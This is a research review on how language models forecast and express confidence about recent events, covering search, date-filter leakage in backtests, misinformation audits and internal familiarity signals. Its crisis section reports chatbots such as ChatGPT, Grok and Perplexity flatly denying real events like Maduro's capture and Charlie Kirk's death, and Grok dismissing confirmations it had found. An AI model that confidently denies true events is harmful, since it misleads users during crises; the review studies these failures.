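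Kale reports that search worsened calibration in all four models. The questions covered older facts that the models could have known without search. The size of the effect is doubtful. GPT-5-mini got 85% right with search, so it can't have been overconfident by more than 15 points, but the reported calibration error is 0.27, or 27 points.

An overconfident search system can still be more confident in the answers that are more likely to be right. *BrowseConf* (2025) tested search agents on BrowseComp, a set of questions about facts that are very hard to find. When the agents were 90% to 94% confident, the best of them was right 53% of the time. But accuracy was close to zero when confidence was below 70%, and more than double the average when confidence was above 95%.

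Search works best when a page contains the answer. In the climate-report test by Lacombe and colleagues, search raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy in judging the scientists' confidence from 45% to 88%. The reports include those confidence levels, so the model could look them up. The result is good evidence that search can correct mistaken beliefs about published facts, but it provides little evidence about its effect on forecasts.

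### How searches of the past reveal the outcome

Many of these results come from backtests, in which a system forecasts a past event and is meant to use only pages from before a chosen date. Researchers usually rely on a search engine's date filter to exclude later pages, but the filter often fails.

El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, measured how often date-filtered searches return information from after the filter date. They collected about 100 pages from Google for each of 393 Metaculus questions, with the filter set to the day the question opened. For 71% of the questions, at least one page contained later information that strongly suggested the outcome, and for 41%, at least one page gave the answer outright. The corresponding figures for DuckDuckGo were 81% and 55%. A language model judged the pages and agreed with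 people on about three-quarters of a sample.

Some pages had changed since their publication date. A database of North Korean missiles was dated 2017 but listed launches up to 2023. The text of a 2016 article revealed nothing, but a list of related stories beside it mentioned a launch in December 2023. Some pages carried wrong dates, such as one supposedly last updated in 2020 that described Finland joining NATO in 2023. Omissions can also reveal outcomes. A timeline of conflict between the US and Iran ran to 2025 and mentioned no war, which showed that none had started by 2024.

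El Lahib and colleagues had GPT-OSS-120B forecast 93 questions from 2025 for which at least one page gave the answer. Its Brier score was 0.244 without documents, 0.242 with pages free of later information, and 0.108 with pages that gave strong hints or the answer. The pages free of later information thus brought no measurable benefit, but there were more than 70 of them per question, and a better selection might have helped.

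By a rough calculation, this leakage could add about 0.046 to a backtest's apparent gain, more than twice what Halawi and colleagues gained from adding news. If pages reveal the answer to 41% of questions, and those questions score 0.129, as in the test with only those pages, while the rest score 0.242, the average is about 0.196. The real effect could be smaller, since a system may miss the revealing page among many others. But El Lahib and colleagues list Halawi and colleagues' study among those that relied on dates to exclude later information, so some of its gain from news may be leakage.

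TimeSeek also used a date filter. Every model gained most from search at the last point before closing, when a page updated only a day or two later could reveal the result. But news published before the forecast is also most informative then, so the timing doesn't show whether leaked results caused the gain.

Leakage can also harm calibration in later use. A model that has read the answer can state 98% confidence and be right nearly every time. Developers who adjust a system's confidence based on such results would find no reason to lower it, and the system would be overconfident about events that nobody has reported yet.

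Removing pages that reveal the outcome doesn't fully solve the problem. Paleka and colleagues point out that search engines rank old pages using later information. When they searched for "wuhan" with a filter for pages from before December 2018, the results prominently featured the Wuhan Institute of Virology, which became famous only during the pandemic. Removing a page that was updated after the event can also make a forecaster look more accurate than it would have been, because the original version may have pointed to the wrong outcome.

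Researchers have tried several stricter methods. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) applies a date filter, uses a language model to look for leaks, limits the dates its other tools can reach, and blocks the websites that settle the questions. *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026) splits the model's reasoning into separate claims and checks whether each could have been known at the time. Lu and Zhang used 17.4 million archived articles instead of live search. They dated each article by when a program had collected it, because the articles' own dates ranged from 1995 to 2029.

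With that stricter control, news made two small models' forecasts worse, and El Lahib and colleagues' leak-free pages didn't improve a larger model's. But in live tournaments, where outcomes can't leak, the best bots search for news and roughly match professional forecasters. These bots may do better because they use stronger models and select sources more carefully. The tournaments didn't include the same bots without search, though, so their results don't show how much the news contributed or how it affected calibration.

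## What happens in a sudden crisis, or when an obscure subject becomes urgent?

In a crisis, people ask chatbots about something that happened an hour ago, when few reports exist and some are wrong. Chatbots have confidently denied several major events in this situation. They have also done well in some broader tests, so judging how common the failures are takes some care.

### Three kinds of surprise

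Some events resemble nothing in a model's training text. In spring 2020, governments told billions of people to stay at home, and a model trained on earlier text would have had no example on that scale. Base rates are little help in such a case, so the model should spread its probability across a wide range of outcomes.

A sudden crisis is usually a familiar kind of event that is unlikely at any given moment. Assassins have killed four US presidents, so models had been trained on plenty of text about such attacks when a gunman shot Donald Trump in July 2024. A model would have been right to give the shooting a low probability beforehand, but it should have raised that probability quickly once it was given reports of the attack.

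A subject few people wrote about can also suddenly matter. OpenAI's GPT-3, released in June 2020, had learned from text that ended in 2019. That text covered SARS, a coronavirus disease that infected about 8,000 people in 2002 and 2003 and killed roughly one in ten of them. A model that applied this death rate to the new coronavirus would have made it look many times deadlier than it was. Models often answer more cautiously when a name is unfamiliar, but "coronavirus" was already a known word, so that wouldn't have helped.

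### Denials of major events

After Donald Trump was shot, Meta programmed its chatbot not to answer questions about the shooting. The company's own account, *Review of Fact-Checking Label and Meta AI Responses* (Kaplan, 2024), attributes this decision to the confusion and conspiracy theories in early reports. In a small number of cases, the chatbot still gave wrong answers, sometimes asserting that the shooting hadn't happened. Kaplan blames training data that ended before the event but doesn't say whether the chatbot had searched the web.

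The refusals came from a rule that Meta imposed, so we can't infer anything from them about the model's own uncertainty. Cercone and Swann (2024) report for the fact-checking site PolitiFact that the refusals also led some users to accuse Meta's chatbot of hiding information about the attack.

In September 2025, a gunman killed the right-wing activist Charlie Kirk at a university in Utah. Grok, xAI's chatbot, described a video of the shooting as "a meme edit" and added that Kirk was "fine and active as ever", according to Engadget's *Grok claimed the Charlie Kirk assassination video was a 'meme edit'*. In another reply, Grok noted that news outlets and President Trump had confirmed the death but still treated it as a meme, much as Gemini 3 Pro mistook real news for satire. By the next morning, Grok's replies acknowledged that Kirk was dead.

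The search company Perplexity's chatbot account on X made similar mistakes. CBS News reports that it called the shooting a "hypothetical scenario" and suggested that a White House statement on the death was fabricated. A day after the killing, it posted that Kirk was "still alive" (The Star's *False AI 'fact-checks' stir online chaos after Kirk assassination*, 2025).

The third case is the US operation in Venezuela on 3 January 2026, when US forces captured President Nicolás Maduro. This too was a familiar kind of event, since the United States had invaded Panama in 1989 and taken its leader to stand trial. A little before 9 am Eastern time that day, Wired asked the free versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, as well as Perplexity, why the United States had done it. Slashdot's *The US Invaded Venezuela and Captured Nicolás Maduro* quotes ChatGPT's reply, which began "That didn't happen."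 ChatGPT then attributed the user's supposed confusion to sensational headlines and social media, according to Marcus's *Why ChatGPT can't be trusted with breaking news*. Perplexity also denied the capture, but Claude and Gemini did not.

Perplexity's reply included the claim that Maduro was president "as of late 2025". That date should have lowered the system's confidence, because information from late 2025 can't rule out something that happened in January 2026.

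### Deciding whether to search

ChatGPT could have searched the web but apparently didn't. When researchers at Columbia University's Tow Center asked it the same question two days later, it searched and answered correctly. CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don't They?* (2026) concludes that the problem was ChatGPT's inconsistency about when to search, because OpenAI is unlikely to have retrained the model in two days. OpenAI may have changed something else in that time, and more had been published by then. But the answers from Claude and Gemini show that the news could already be found on the first morning.

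Searching is slow and expensive, so companies use automated systems to decide which questions need it. Perplexity told Wired that its system had flagged the question as "likely fraud" and so gave it less computing power. According to CJR, such systems could also mistakenly treat the training data as sufficient. Overconfidence about an old fact would then prevent the search that would correct it.

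A user's question about an event can be evidence that the event happened. Suppose a model gives a 1% chance that the United States has captured Maduro since its cutoff, and a user asks why the United States captured him. Many more people would ask this if the capture had happened than if it hadn't. If the question is 500 times as likely when the capture has happened, the odds rise from 1:99 to 500:99, or a probability of about 83%. Even with a much lower ratio, the probability would be too high for a flat denial, and the model would have good reason to search.

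The ratio should be lower when many people might be asking about the same false rumour. A model that always trusted the user's premise would make the opposite mistake of accepting false claims, which is the mistake most chatbot audits test for.

### Tests made of false claims

NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) describes a test with NewsGuard, a company that tracks false claims online. NPR and NewsGuard took 15 false stories from Russia, China and Iran that had first appeared since December 2025, and wrote two questions about each. One question was neutral, and the other assumed the story was true. For example, one asked why Ukraine had bombed a monastery that Russia had in fact shelled. In mid-July they put the 30 questions to six popular chatbots, all with internet access.

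The chatbots debunked the false stories about three-quarters of the time. Search engines failed to challenge a false story more often than the chatbots did. A search engine failed if every relevant link on its first page of results repeated the story.

In one of the failures, NPR asked about Ukrainian soldiers staying in France illegally, and Meta AI attributed the story to the magazine *Le Point*, which had never published it. The chatbot said it had found no official confirmation, but only in the sixth paragraph and again at the end, so a reader who stopped early would have seen only a confident answer.

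NPR's result is encouraging about how chatbots handle propaganda, but it is little evidence of how they handle real surprises, because every story in the test was false. A chatbot that denied everything would have got full marks, but it would also have wrongly denied Maduro's capture. NewsGuard had also written a fact-check of each story, so the chatbots may have had an easier task than they would in the first hours of a crisis.

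The latest NewsGuard audit had about the same result as NPR's test, even though NewsGuard's own audits sound worse. NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) found that 11 chatbots repeated false claims more than 28% of the time in January 2026. NPR's figure implies that its six chatbots failed or gave muddled answers about 25% of the time. The gap means little because the two tests used different claims and chatbots.

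NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* compares two earlier audits, from a period when chatbots gained search. Chatbots declined 31% of questions in August 2024 and none in August 2025. Over the same year, the share of questions on which they repeated a false claim almost doubled, to 35%. Some of that rise comes from answering more questions. If the 2024 share was about 18%, the rate among questions they actually answered rose from about 26% (18 out of 69) to 35%, which is a real deterioration but much less than a doubling.

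These tests are harder when reliable reports are scarce or arrive later than false ones, as was often the case for breaking news in June 2025. NewsGuard (2025) measured a failure rate of 40% that month, but this includes cases where a chatbot declined to answer, which may be the best response in the first hour of a crisis.

The British fact-checking charity Full Fact (2026) found 39 major errors over five months when it asked models about fake images and false claims in circulation. Some errors came before Full Fact had written about the claim, which may be excusable, but others came afterward, when the model either didn't find the correction or didn't use it. Because 39 is a count, it can't be compared with NPR's or NewsGuard's percentages.

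Chatbots' answers can also change from day to day. Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* tested leading chatbots with the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks. Many answers were accurate, but the chatbots sometimes presented outdated information as current, and a few were clearly inconsistent. A one-off test like Wired's may therefore fall on a day when a chatbot performs unusually badly, or miss a problem that appears the next day.

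### A wider sample of the news

*Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on how often chatbots get recent news wrong. Each day for two weeks in February 2026, the researchers took the top articles from six BBC services, in six languages, and had a model write multiple-choice questions about specific details. Six chatbots then answered 2,100 questions, usually within a day of publication. Because the questions came from whatever the BBC had published, the sample doesn't favour stories that chatbots were known to get wrong.

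Four of the six chatbots got more than 90% right with search, but accuracy without it was 51% to 61%. In a one-day check, accuracy fell by about 16 points when the chatbots had to answer in their own words, so 90% is optimistic for ordinary use.

Suzgun and colleagues also sorted the 1,497 errors by cause. More than 70% came from finding nothing relevant or the wrong source. In 123 cases, about 1% of all 12,600 answers, a chatbot overrode what it had found with its own reasoning or prior beliefs, as Grok seems to have done after Kirk's death. The rate could well be higher for shocking news, because most BBC stories are easy to believe.

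Chatbots that had scored 88% to 96% on sound questions scored only 19% to 70% when the researchers slipped a false detail into the question. The most easily misled model accepted the false detail 64% of the time. The false details were small changes to real stories, of the kind a user might make by misremembering, and may be harder to catch than a propaganda story that fact-checkers have already debunked.

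Other audits report far higher error rates, mainly because they count differently. Forum AI's *Introducing NewsBench* reports that 41% of Claude's answers and 43% of Grok's contained at least one false claim. If each claim has a 95% chance of being right, an answer with ten claims contains an error 40% of the time (1 − 0.95¹⁰), so these figures are compatible with fairly accurate chatbots. The Star's *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026), which covers the same company's research, reports that answers about elections failed 90% of the time, but that figure combines accuracy, bias and choice of sources. The article also reports that many wrong answers sounded misleadingly confident. Forum AI gives examples of errors users might not notice, such as a share price that is off by a few dollars.

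### When only a few sources exist

Search helps least with subjects that few reliable pages cover. In the BBC test, searches failed mostly on local details, such as incidents in villages and statements by people whom English-language media rarely mention. Every chatbot did worst in Hindi, where average accuracy was 79%, compared with 89% to 91% in the other five languages, partly because the BBC's Hindi service publishes more local stories.

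The wrong answers often came from a source on a related subject. One question asked what share of the world's merchant sailors are Indian. The BBC's Hindi article gave 7%, but English-language pages gave 10% to 12%, and a model based its answer on those pages. Such an answer can look well supported because the number appears on a real page. Suzgun and colleagues say these answers show misplaced confidence, though they mainly measured accuracy, not confidence.

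The problem seems worse when false information fills the gap. NPR cites a working paper by Morgan Wack of the University of Zurich, which found that AI tools are wrong more often when questionable sources are plentiful and reliable ones are scarce. Adding fact-checks to a model's training text may improve its answers a lot, but that takes time people don't have in a crisis.

Voting rules are a more predictable example. Few people read about postal ballot deadlines for most of the year, but millions need them in the same month, and the rules can change between elections. NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers* (2026) reports a test of seven chatbots before the November US midterm elections. In October, 14% of their answers on voting logistics were wrong or outdated. The rate ranged from one in ten for ChatGPT to one in three for Claude. Anthropic said some of Claude's safeguards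 may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface, but the nonprofit behind the test says it got similar results on the website.

Older, controlled evidence also suggests that models without search do poorly when the subject suddenly changes. Lazaridou and colleagues found that the small models they tested were especially bad at predicting words that were new or had suddenly become common. Their test ended just before the pandemic, which brought many more such words into common use within weeks.

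### Forecasts on the eve of a war

Models can also be asked about a crisis before it begins. Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *When AI Navigates the Fog of War*, studied the war that began when the United States and Israel struck Iran on 28 February 2026, after the cutoffs of the models they tested. They chose 11 moments from 27 February to 6 March. For each, they gave the models earlier news and asked for probabilities on questions such as whether the United States would strike Iranian territory.

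On 27 February, the models generally predicted that the crisis was heading towards open war. Claude Sonnet 4.6 reasoned that the US military build-up had become too large to reverse easily. Their forecasts differed more on whether the United States would put sanctions or diplomacy ahead of military action. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Flash gave this a much higher probability than Claude did, because mediators had reported progress in talks.

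This suggests that models can take an unusual danger seriously when the news points to it, but there are two reasons to discount the result. First, the researchers wrote the questions knowing what had happened. One question for 27 February is about what "the announcement of Operation Epic Fury" signals, which reveals that a named operation exists. Second, the model may have had access to later news. An answer the paper lists under 28 February discusses the appointment of Mojtaba Khamenei as Iran's supreme leader, which the paper's own timeline dates to 3 March. The other possibility is that the answer was generated for a later date.

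Li, Li and Zhou focus on how the models reasoned and don't treat their study as a conventional benchmark. The larger difficulty in using it to judge calibration is that they studied this crisis because it turned into a war.

### The selection trap

Suppose a perfectly calibrated forecaster gives a 5% chance to each of 100 possible shocks, such as a coup in a particular country this year. About five of them will happen. Someone who looks back only at those will see that the forecaster gave each one just 5%, and may wrongly conclude that the forecasts were terrible. The average Brier score, where lower is better, is about 0.90 for the shocks that happened but about 0.05 for all 100 forecasts.

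| Forecast | Score on the 5 shocks that happened | Score on all 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% every time | 0.90 | 0.05 |
| 50% every time | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Anyone who examines only the disasters will prefer the alarmist who always says 50%, although that forecaster is far worse overall. The same problem can affect the Iran study, where a model that predicted war in every stand-off would seem accurate. Only tests on similar build-ups that ended peacefully could show that it wasn't.

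Even a complete list of possible shocks has to be long to test whether a forecaster is calibrated. If a forecaster gives each of 100 independent shocks a 5% chance and ten happen instead of the expected five, the forecaster might still be calibrated, because a true rate of 5% produces ten or more about 3% of the time. So 100 independent events are barely enough to detect that shocks are twice as common as forecast. Real shocks are often linked, so the list would usually need to be longer still.

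Denials after the event are also subject to selection. If a chatbot without search gets questions about 1,000 dramatic events, 999 of them invented, and rejects them all with 99.9% confidence, it is perfectly calibrated, but its denial of the one real event will make the news. The chatbot looks much worse if we count users instead of events, because huge numbers of people ask about the real event on the same morning, and nearly every denial they get is wrong.

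This objection mostly doesn't apply to Wired's test. All four chatbots got the same question at about the same time, and two of them got the event right, so the event's improbability doesn't excuse the other two's denials. Nor does it excuse Grok's reply about Kirk, which mentioned the confirmations of his death and dismissed them. These cases show that chatbots with access to the news can be confidently wrong about a major event, but not how often this happens, because journalists have little reason to report correct answers.

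A test can measure how often chatbots err only if its questions are chosen without regard to how the chatbots will do. The BBC test and live tournaments meet this condition, but they contain few true shocks. A better test would collect surprising reports within an hour of publication, mix them with equally surprising invented ones, ask each chatbot for the probability that each event had happened, and record whether it searched. A chatbot that denied everything would then score no better than one that believed everything, and the probabilities would show whether confidence falls when reports are few.

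## Does confidence follow the novelty of the situation, or something else?

A model's confidence could fall during a crisis because the event is recent, because it is unlike anything in the training text, or because the question is hard. Only the second of these is a response to novelty. Experiments from 2026 suggest that confidence often follows how readily the model settles on one answer, rather than how novel the situation is.

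### What a yes would require

If confidence follows novelty, it falls as situations become less familiar, and by about as much as accuracy does. Suppose a model's accuracy is 80% on familiar questions and 40% on unfamiliar ones, while its average confidence is 82% on the familiar questions and 70% on the unfamiliar ones. Its confidence falls by 12 points while its accuracy falls by 40, so its overconfidence grows from 2 points to 30.

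If a model's confidence follows the novelty of the situation, it should also fall when the model has a ready but outdated answer. A model asked who won a match played after its training cutoff has no answer to recall, so it will spread its guesses over several teams, and that alone may lower its confidence. If a state has changed governors since the cutoff, the model can still recall the former governor's name. If its confidence falls for the match but not for the governor, it is responding to the lack of an answer rather than to the change in the world.

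### Recency, unfamiliarity and difficulty

A model's confidence might drop after its cutoff because a question is recent, unfamiliar or hard, and these can occur separately. The winner of this year's Super Bowl is a recent fact about a familiar kind of event. A village council's decision in 2015 is old, but hardly any text mentions it. Multiplying two five-digit numbers is a familiar task that is hard for a small model. Recent questions are often unfamiliar and hard as well, so a drop in confidence after the cutoff doesn't show which of the three caused it. If the model's confidence depended only on difficulty, it would stay confident about an easy-looking question whose answer had changed.

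A question's difficulty and its familiarity can vary independently. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* measured the difficulty of 1,000 factual questions by running GPT-4o on each one 20 times, with the options in different orders, and counting how often it was right. It also scored how closely each question matched text found by a search. The two measures had a correlation of only 0.03. The match score is a crude stand-in for familiarity, but the result suggests that researchers can't control for one by measuring the other.

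*Beyond Calibration* (Kale, 2026) comes close to testing the effect of unfamiliarity separately from that of recency. Three native speakers of Marathi, an Indian language, wrote 201 questions about local events that Marathi news outlets had reported before the models' cutoffs. One question was where in the city of Nashik a tribunal had halted tree-felling in 2022. For each question, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 estimated their chance of answering correctly, answered, and then rated their answer. For comparison, the models did the same with 750 general trivia questions in English and in Marathi translation.

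| Model | Questions | ECE before answering | AUROC before answering |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | English trivia | 0.195 | 0.567 |
| GPT-5.4 | Local Marathi | 0.421 | 0.521 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | English trivia | 0.071 | 0.656 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Local Marathi | 0.378 | 0.558 |

Translating the trivia questions raised the error by only 0.010 for GPT-5.4 and 0.051 for Claude, so language seems to matter little. On the local questions, the models' estimates were barely different for questions they could answer and questions they couldn't. Having the models rate a finished answer helped, but the errors were still 0.287 and 0.255. ECE doesn't distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence, but the most likely explanation is that accuracy fell much further than confidence. Kale warns that the two sets of questions also differ in other ways, so we can't attribute the whole gap to local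 knowledge. Still, calibration can apparently get much worse even when the questions don't involve events after the cutoff.

A cleaner experiment would start with one open model and a copy trained further on a year of newer text, as Öncel and colleagues did for other purposes. Questions about that year would be after the cutoff for the original model and before it for the copy, with exactly the same wording. The researchers would then sort the questions in three ways:

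- by familiarity, with yearly awards and scheduled elections on one side and events without close precedent on the other;
- by difficulty, measured by how often a much older model, which can't know any of the outcomes, guesses correctly;
- by whether an earlier answer existed that has since become wrong.

These eight groups would have 200 questions each, or 1,600 in all, giving each accuracy figure a margin of error of about 7 points. If confidence follows novelty, the original model should be less confident than the copy in all eight groups, by about as much as it is less accurate. If confidence follows the ease of finding an answer, the two models should be almost equally confident in the groups where an old answer exists.

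### Training a model to predict its own accuracy

The most informative study so far is *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition* (Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer, 2026). The researchers trained ten open models, nearly all with 3 to 9 billion weights, to predict whether they would get a multiple-choice question right before answering it. The questions came from general science and humanities, medicine, and arithmetic. Whole topics were kept out of this training for use in testing, so a model trained on surgery and pharmacology, for example, was tested on ophthalmology.

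For each question, they read the probability that the original model gave to every option. They counted the probability of the right option as the model's accuracy. They also computed how concentrated the probabilities were:

consistency = 1 − H / ln M

H is the entropy of the probabilities and M is the number of options. Consistency is 0 when a model spreads its probability evenly across the options and 1 when it puts all of it on a single option, whether or not that option is right.

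Before training, the models' confidence had almost no correlation with their accuracy (0.04 on average). After training, the average correlation was 0.73, and every model improved on every set of questions. The size of the gain is uncertain because the measurement changed too. Before training, the models wrote a percentage within five tokens, without the chat format that some of them were built for, and they might have done better in an ordinary conversation. After training, a small classifier estimated confidence from their activations.

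Whether the models' trained confidence followed accuracy or consistency more closely depended on the questions. On unfamiliar medical topics, the trained confidence of Qwen3.5 9B correlated more strongly with consistency (0.94) than with accuracy (0.81). It was high when the model reliably chose the same option, whether right or wrong. With four options, it never fell below 25%, although the model's accuracy on many questions was close to zero. On arithmetic, confidence correlated more strongly with accuracy (0.99) than with consistency (0.84).

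Yax and colleagues attribute the reversal to how similar the held-out questions were to those used in training. The held-out arithmetic task was multiplication by a single digit, and the training set included addition with single digits and multiplication with longer numbers. A model could therefore estimate its accuracy from how well it did on very similar problems. Ophthalmology differs more from surgery than these arithmetic tasks differ from each other.

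Further results suggest that arithmetic is not simply a special case. Confidence also tracked consistency on arithmetic in models trained on medicine or general questions, and it switched to tracking consistency when models trained on arithmetic were tested on other subjects. Across 38,581 test questions, confidence moved away from accuracy and towards consistency as the distance from the training questions grew. The correlation between distance and this shift was 0.49, so distance explains only about a quarter of the variation.

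Consistency also appeared first in training, and accuracy came later and stayed local. When the researchers attached the classifier to the middle of the network, the models still tracked consistency but mostly stopped tracking accuracy. The signal therefore isn't just a copy of the output probabilities, which the network computes at its end.

None of these questions was about events after a cutoff, but the findings suggest two ways a model could fail on such events. If a question is unlike anything in the confidence training, the model would have to rely on consistency. A question about who governs a state this year looks much like earlier questions about governors, so a model that did well on those might be just as confident about this one, even if the governor has since changed.

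### When the same outdated answer comes every time

Suppose a model has to pick a state's governor from four names. It puts 97% on the governor at its cutoff and 1% on each of the others. The entropy is

H = −(0.97 × ln 0.97 + 3 × 0.01 × ln 0.01) ≈ 0.168

Since ln 4 is about 1.386, the consistency is 1 − 0.168/1.386, or 0.88. If someone else has taken office, the model's accuracy is zero, but its consistency is still 0.88.

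| Question | Probabilities of the four options | Consistency | Share of picks that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governor, same as at the cutoff | 97%, 1%, 1%, 1% | 0.88 | 100% |
| Governor, replaced since the cutoff | 97%, 1%, 1%, 1% | 0.88 | 0% |
| Winner of a later four-team tournament | 25% each | 0 | about 25% |

Consistency works reasonably well for the tournament, where the model has no stored answer and its guesses vary. It fails for the replaced governor, because the model's output is the same as it was before the governor was replaced.

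Averages can hide this failure. If 20 of 100 governors have been replaced, a model that bases its confidence on consistency gives 88% confidence for every answer and is right 80% of the time. It is overconfident by 8 points on average, but by 88 points on the questions where the fact changed. Lowering its confidence to 80% on every answer would bring the calibration error to zero but wouldn't help a user find the 20 wrong names.

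Yax and colleagues suggest that errors a model makes consistently may not be detectable from its internal state, because a false belief can produce the same internal signal as a true one. That may be right for a false statement the model learned as fact. An outdated fact may be easier to detect, because a model can learn from its training data that governors are replaced, even if the data ends before the latest replacement.

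### Low confidence in events, high confidence in claims

A model's confidence about an event can differ greatly from its confidence in a claim about that event, as one study shows. For *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism*, Guo, Ye and colleagues (2026) needed claims that OpenAI's small GPT-4o-mini model couldn't check from memory. They gave it 20 news topics and asked when each event took place, what it knew about the event, and how confident it was on a scale of 1 to 5. For eight topics, including the 2024 Paris Olympics and the Baltimore bridge collapse, it placed the event after its October 2023 cutoff, recalled no facts and gave a confidence of 1. It gave a confidence of 4 for the other 12.

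The model's confidence seems to follow recency only roughly. Many of the 12 topics were long-running subjects such as climate change and immigration policy. The eight supposedly unknown topics included violent crime, which is not new, and Project 2025, a conservative plan for the US government that began in 2022. The model may have responded partly to whether the description sounded like a single dated event.

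Guo and colleagues then had another model write 800 false claims about the eight topics, and asked GPT-4o-mini to give a verdict on each, with its confidence and the basis for its judgement. GPT-4o-mini reported no reliable basis for 398 claims, and its confidence on these averaged 2.31 out of 5. It cited general knowledge for another 370, nearly half the total, and its confidence on these averaged 4.36, although it had just reported knowing nothing about the events.

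That isn't necessarily a mistake. One can reject a claim that the World Economic Forum implants microchips in people without knowing what happened at its 2024 meeting. The model also reported having no basis least often for claims about that meeting, at 17%, compared with 55% to 63% for the Olympics, the bridge and two other topics. But all 800 claims were false, so a model that rejected everything would have been right every time. The test can't show whether a confidence of 4.36 was justified, or whether the model would be just as sure in rejecting a true report that sounded like an old conspiracy theory. ChatGPT's denial that US forces had captured Maduro suggests this can happen.

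A comparison with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash also suggests that these ratings depend more on the claim than on the date. Gemini's cutoff was January 2025, after most of the events, yet it reported no basis for judging 105 of the 240 false claims in the main experiment, close to GPT-4o-mini's 108. As Guo and colleagues point out, nobody had circulated these claims, so a model could have learned a lot about an event in training and still have no basis for judging the claim.

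The model was more cautious about true claims. In the main experiment, GPT-4o-mini played various US adults and rated how believable each claim was from 1 to 7. Forty true claims about the same events averaged 4.03, and the false claims for which it had no basis averaged 3.75. The model barely distinguished the two groups, and both averages were close to the midpoint of 4. This is close to what we would want from a model that knows nothing about an event, although individual ratings can be confidently wrong in both directions and still average near the middle.

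### Internal signals of familiarity

A model's activations may differ between familiar and unfamiliar names even if its answers don't reflect the difference. *Sparse-Autoencoder-Guided Internal Representation Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2025) describes a method that Ferrando and colleagues introduced in 2024 for finding this difference. Researchers feed a model familiar names, such as Harry Potter, and invented ones, such as Jaime Vasquez. They record the activations at the last token of each name and use a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to split them into many features. They then look for features that respond mostly to familiar names or mostly to unfamiliar ones.

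Brzezinka (2026), in *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?*, reports that strengthening or weakening these features changes how often a model refuses or makes things up. Brzezinka's own experiment uses a simpler signal, which is how concentrated a model's activity is in a few neurons before it starts to answer. The models were four versions of Bielik, a Polish model family, with 1.5 to 11 billion weights. Each got 504 questions about athletes, cities, writers and musicians. A third of the names were famous, a third real but obscure, and a third invented.

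The signal separated famous names from invented ones with an AUROC of 0.95 to 1.00. It separated famous names from obscure real ones equally well, so it wasn't just detecting names that looked fake. Yet of 2,520 answers about athletes, two were refusals and one was hedged. The rest were plain assertions, including the answers about invented athletes. The prompt probably contributed, because it limited answers to one sentence and didn't include the option of not knowing.

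Familiarity with a name was also a poor guide to whether the answer was right. The smallest model recognised famous athletes almost perfectly but gave fully correct answers about none of the 42, while the largest gave fully correct answers about 19. The grading was strict because all five sampled answers had to be correct and the grader made no allowance for answers cut off by a length limit. Under a more lenient standard, the figures were 6 and 33. Under both standards, the ability to recognise a name seems to develop well before reliable knowledge about the person.

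Sampling five answers and comparing their meanings was a better way to tell right from wrong answers about famous athletes, with an AUROC of up to 0.87. Consistency is therefore often a useful guide to correctness, but it can mislead when a model is consistent for a bad reason.

A model's internal confidence signal can also affect its behavior. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* tested this in Google's Gemma 3 27B. The researchers took 25 questions the model had answered correctly with high confidence and 25 it had answered correctly with low confidence, and computed the average difference in activations between the two groups. Because all 50 answers were correct, this difference reflects confidence rather than knowledge. Adding it to the activations while the model worked on other questions made the model abstain less, and subtracting it made the model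 abstain more. The researchers also found that stated confidence and output probabilities each captured only part of the information in the activations.

If a model acts on its internal confidence, errors in that confidence matter even when nobody asks for a number.

### Small models that never voice doubt

Chen, Lian and colleagues (2026), in *Internal Knowledge Without External Expression*, asked whether a model learns to express doubt from ordinary text alone. They trained a model with 318 million weights only on Classical Chinese and compared it with seven older English and Japanese models, none of which had been trained to follow instructions. All eight were small by current standards, with 110 million to 1.56 billion weights.

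The Chinese model predicted descriptions of real history better than descriptions of invented history, with an average perplexity of 31 for 92 real events and 75 for 92 invented ones. Perplexity was highest, at 133, when a real person did something impossible, such as the poet Su Shi presenting the art of flight to the court. Six of the eight models showed a clear difference between real and invented history, and the two smallest Japanese models did not.

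Despite this greater surprise, none of the eight models used phrases like "I don't know" significantly more often on unfamiliar questions. The largest English model, GPT-2 XL, continued a sentence about the population of Mars with "6.6 billion people". The Chinese model expressed doubt in 8.3% of answers to familiar questions and only 3.5% of answers to unfamiliar ones. Chen and colleagues attribute this to court etiquette, because officials in the old texts often call themselves ignorant before giving a detailed answer. The model had learned to use such phrases where they usually appear in text, rather than to signal a lack of knowledge.

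The samples are too small to rule out modest effects. The doubt test used 10 familiar and 20 unfamiliar questions for the English models, and five of each for the Japanese ones. GPT-2 XL expressed doubt slightly more often on unfamiliar questions (4.7% against 2.7%), and the test could easily miss a real difference of that size. It also counted only set phrases, so it would miss other forms of hedging.

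The study provides little evidence about how current assistants behave, since several of them decline most questions about events after their cutoffs. But it supports the idea that post-training creates this behaviour, so an expression of doubt may reflect a stylistic habit more than what the model knows.

### A separate detector of novelty

If a model judges novelty badly, developers could have another program judge it instead. Mouchon (2026), in *Surprise as a Signal for Plasticity and Metacognition*, built a system in which a small detector compares each question or image with a store of concepts that users have taught it and computes a novelty score from the closest match. The system tells a language model to answer confidently if the score is below 0.35, to hedge if it is between 0.35 and 0.65, and to admit that the concept is new and ask for an explanation if it is above 0.65.

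Mouchon tested how well the detector and the language model could each separate 15 taught concepts from 15 untaught ones, and repeated the test with eight different selections. The language models available to the system had 7 billion and 12 billion weights.

| Signal | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Separate detector | 0.966 |
| Confidence the model stated | 0.618 |
| Probability the model gave to knowing the concept | 0.292 |

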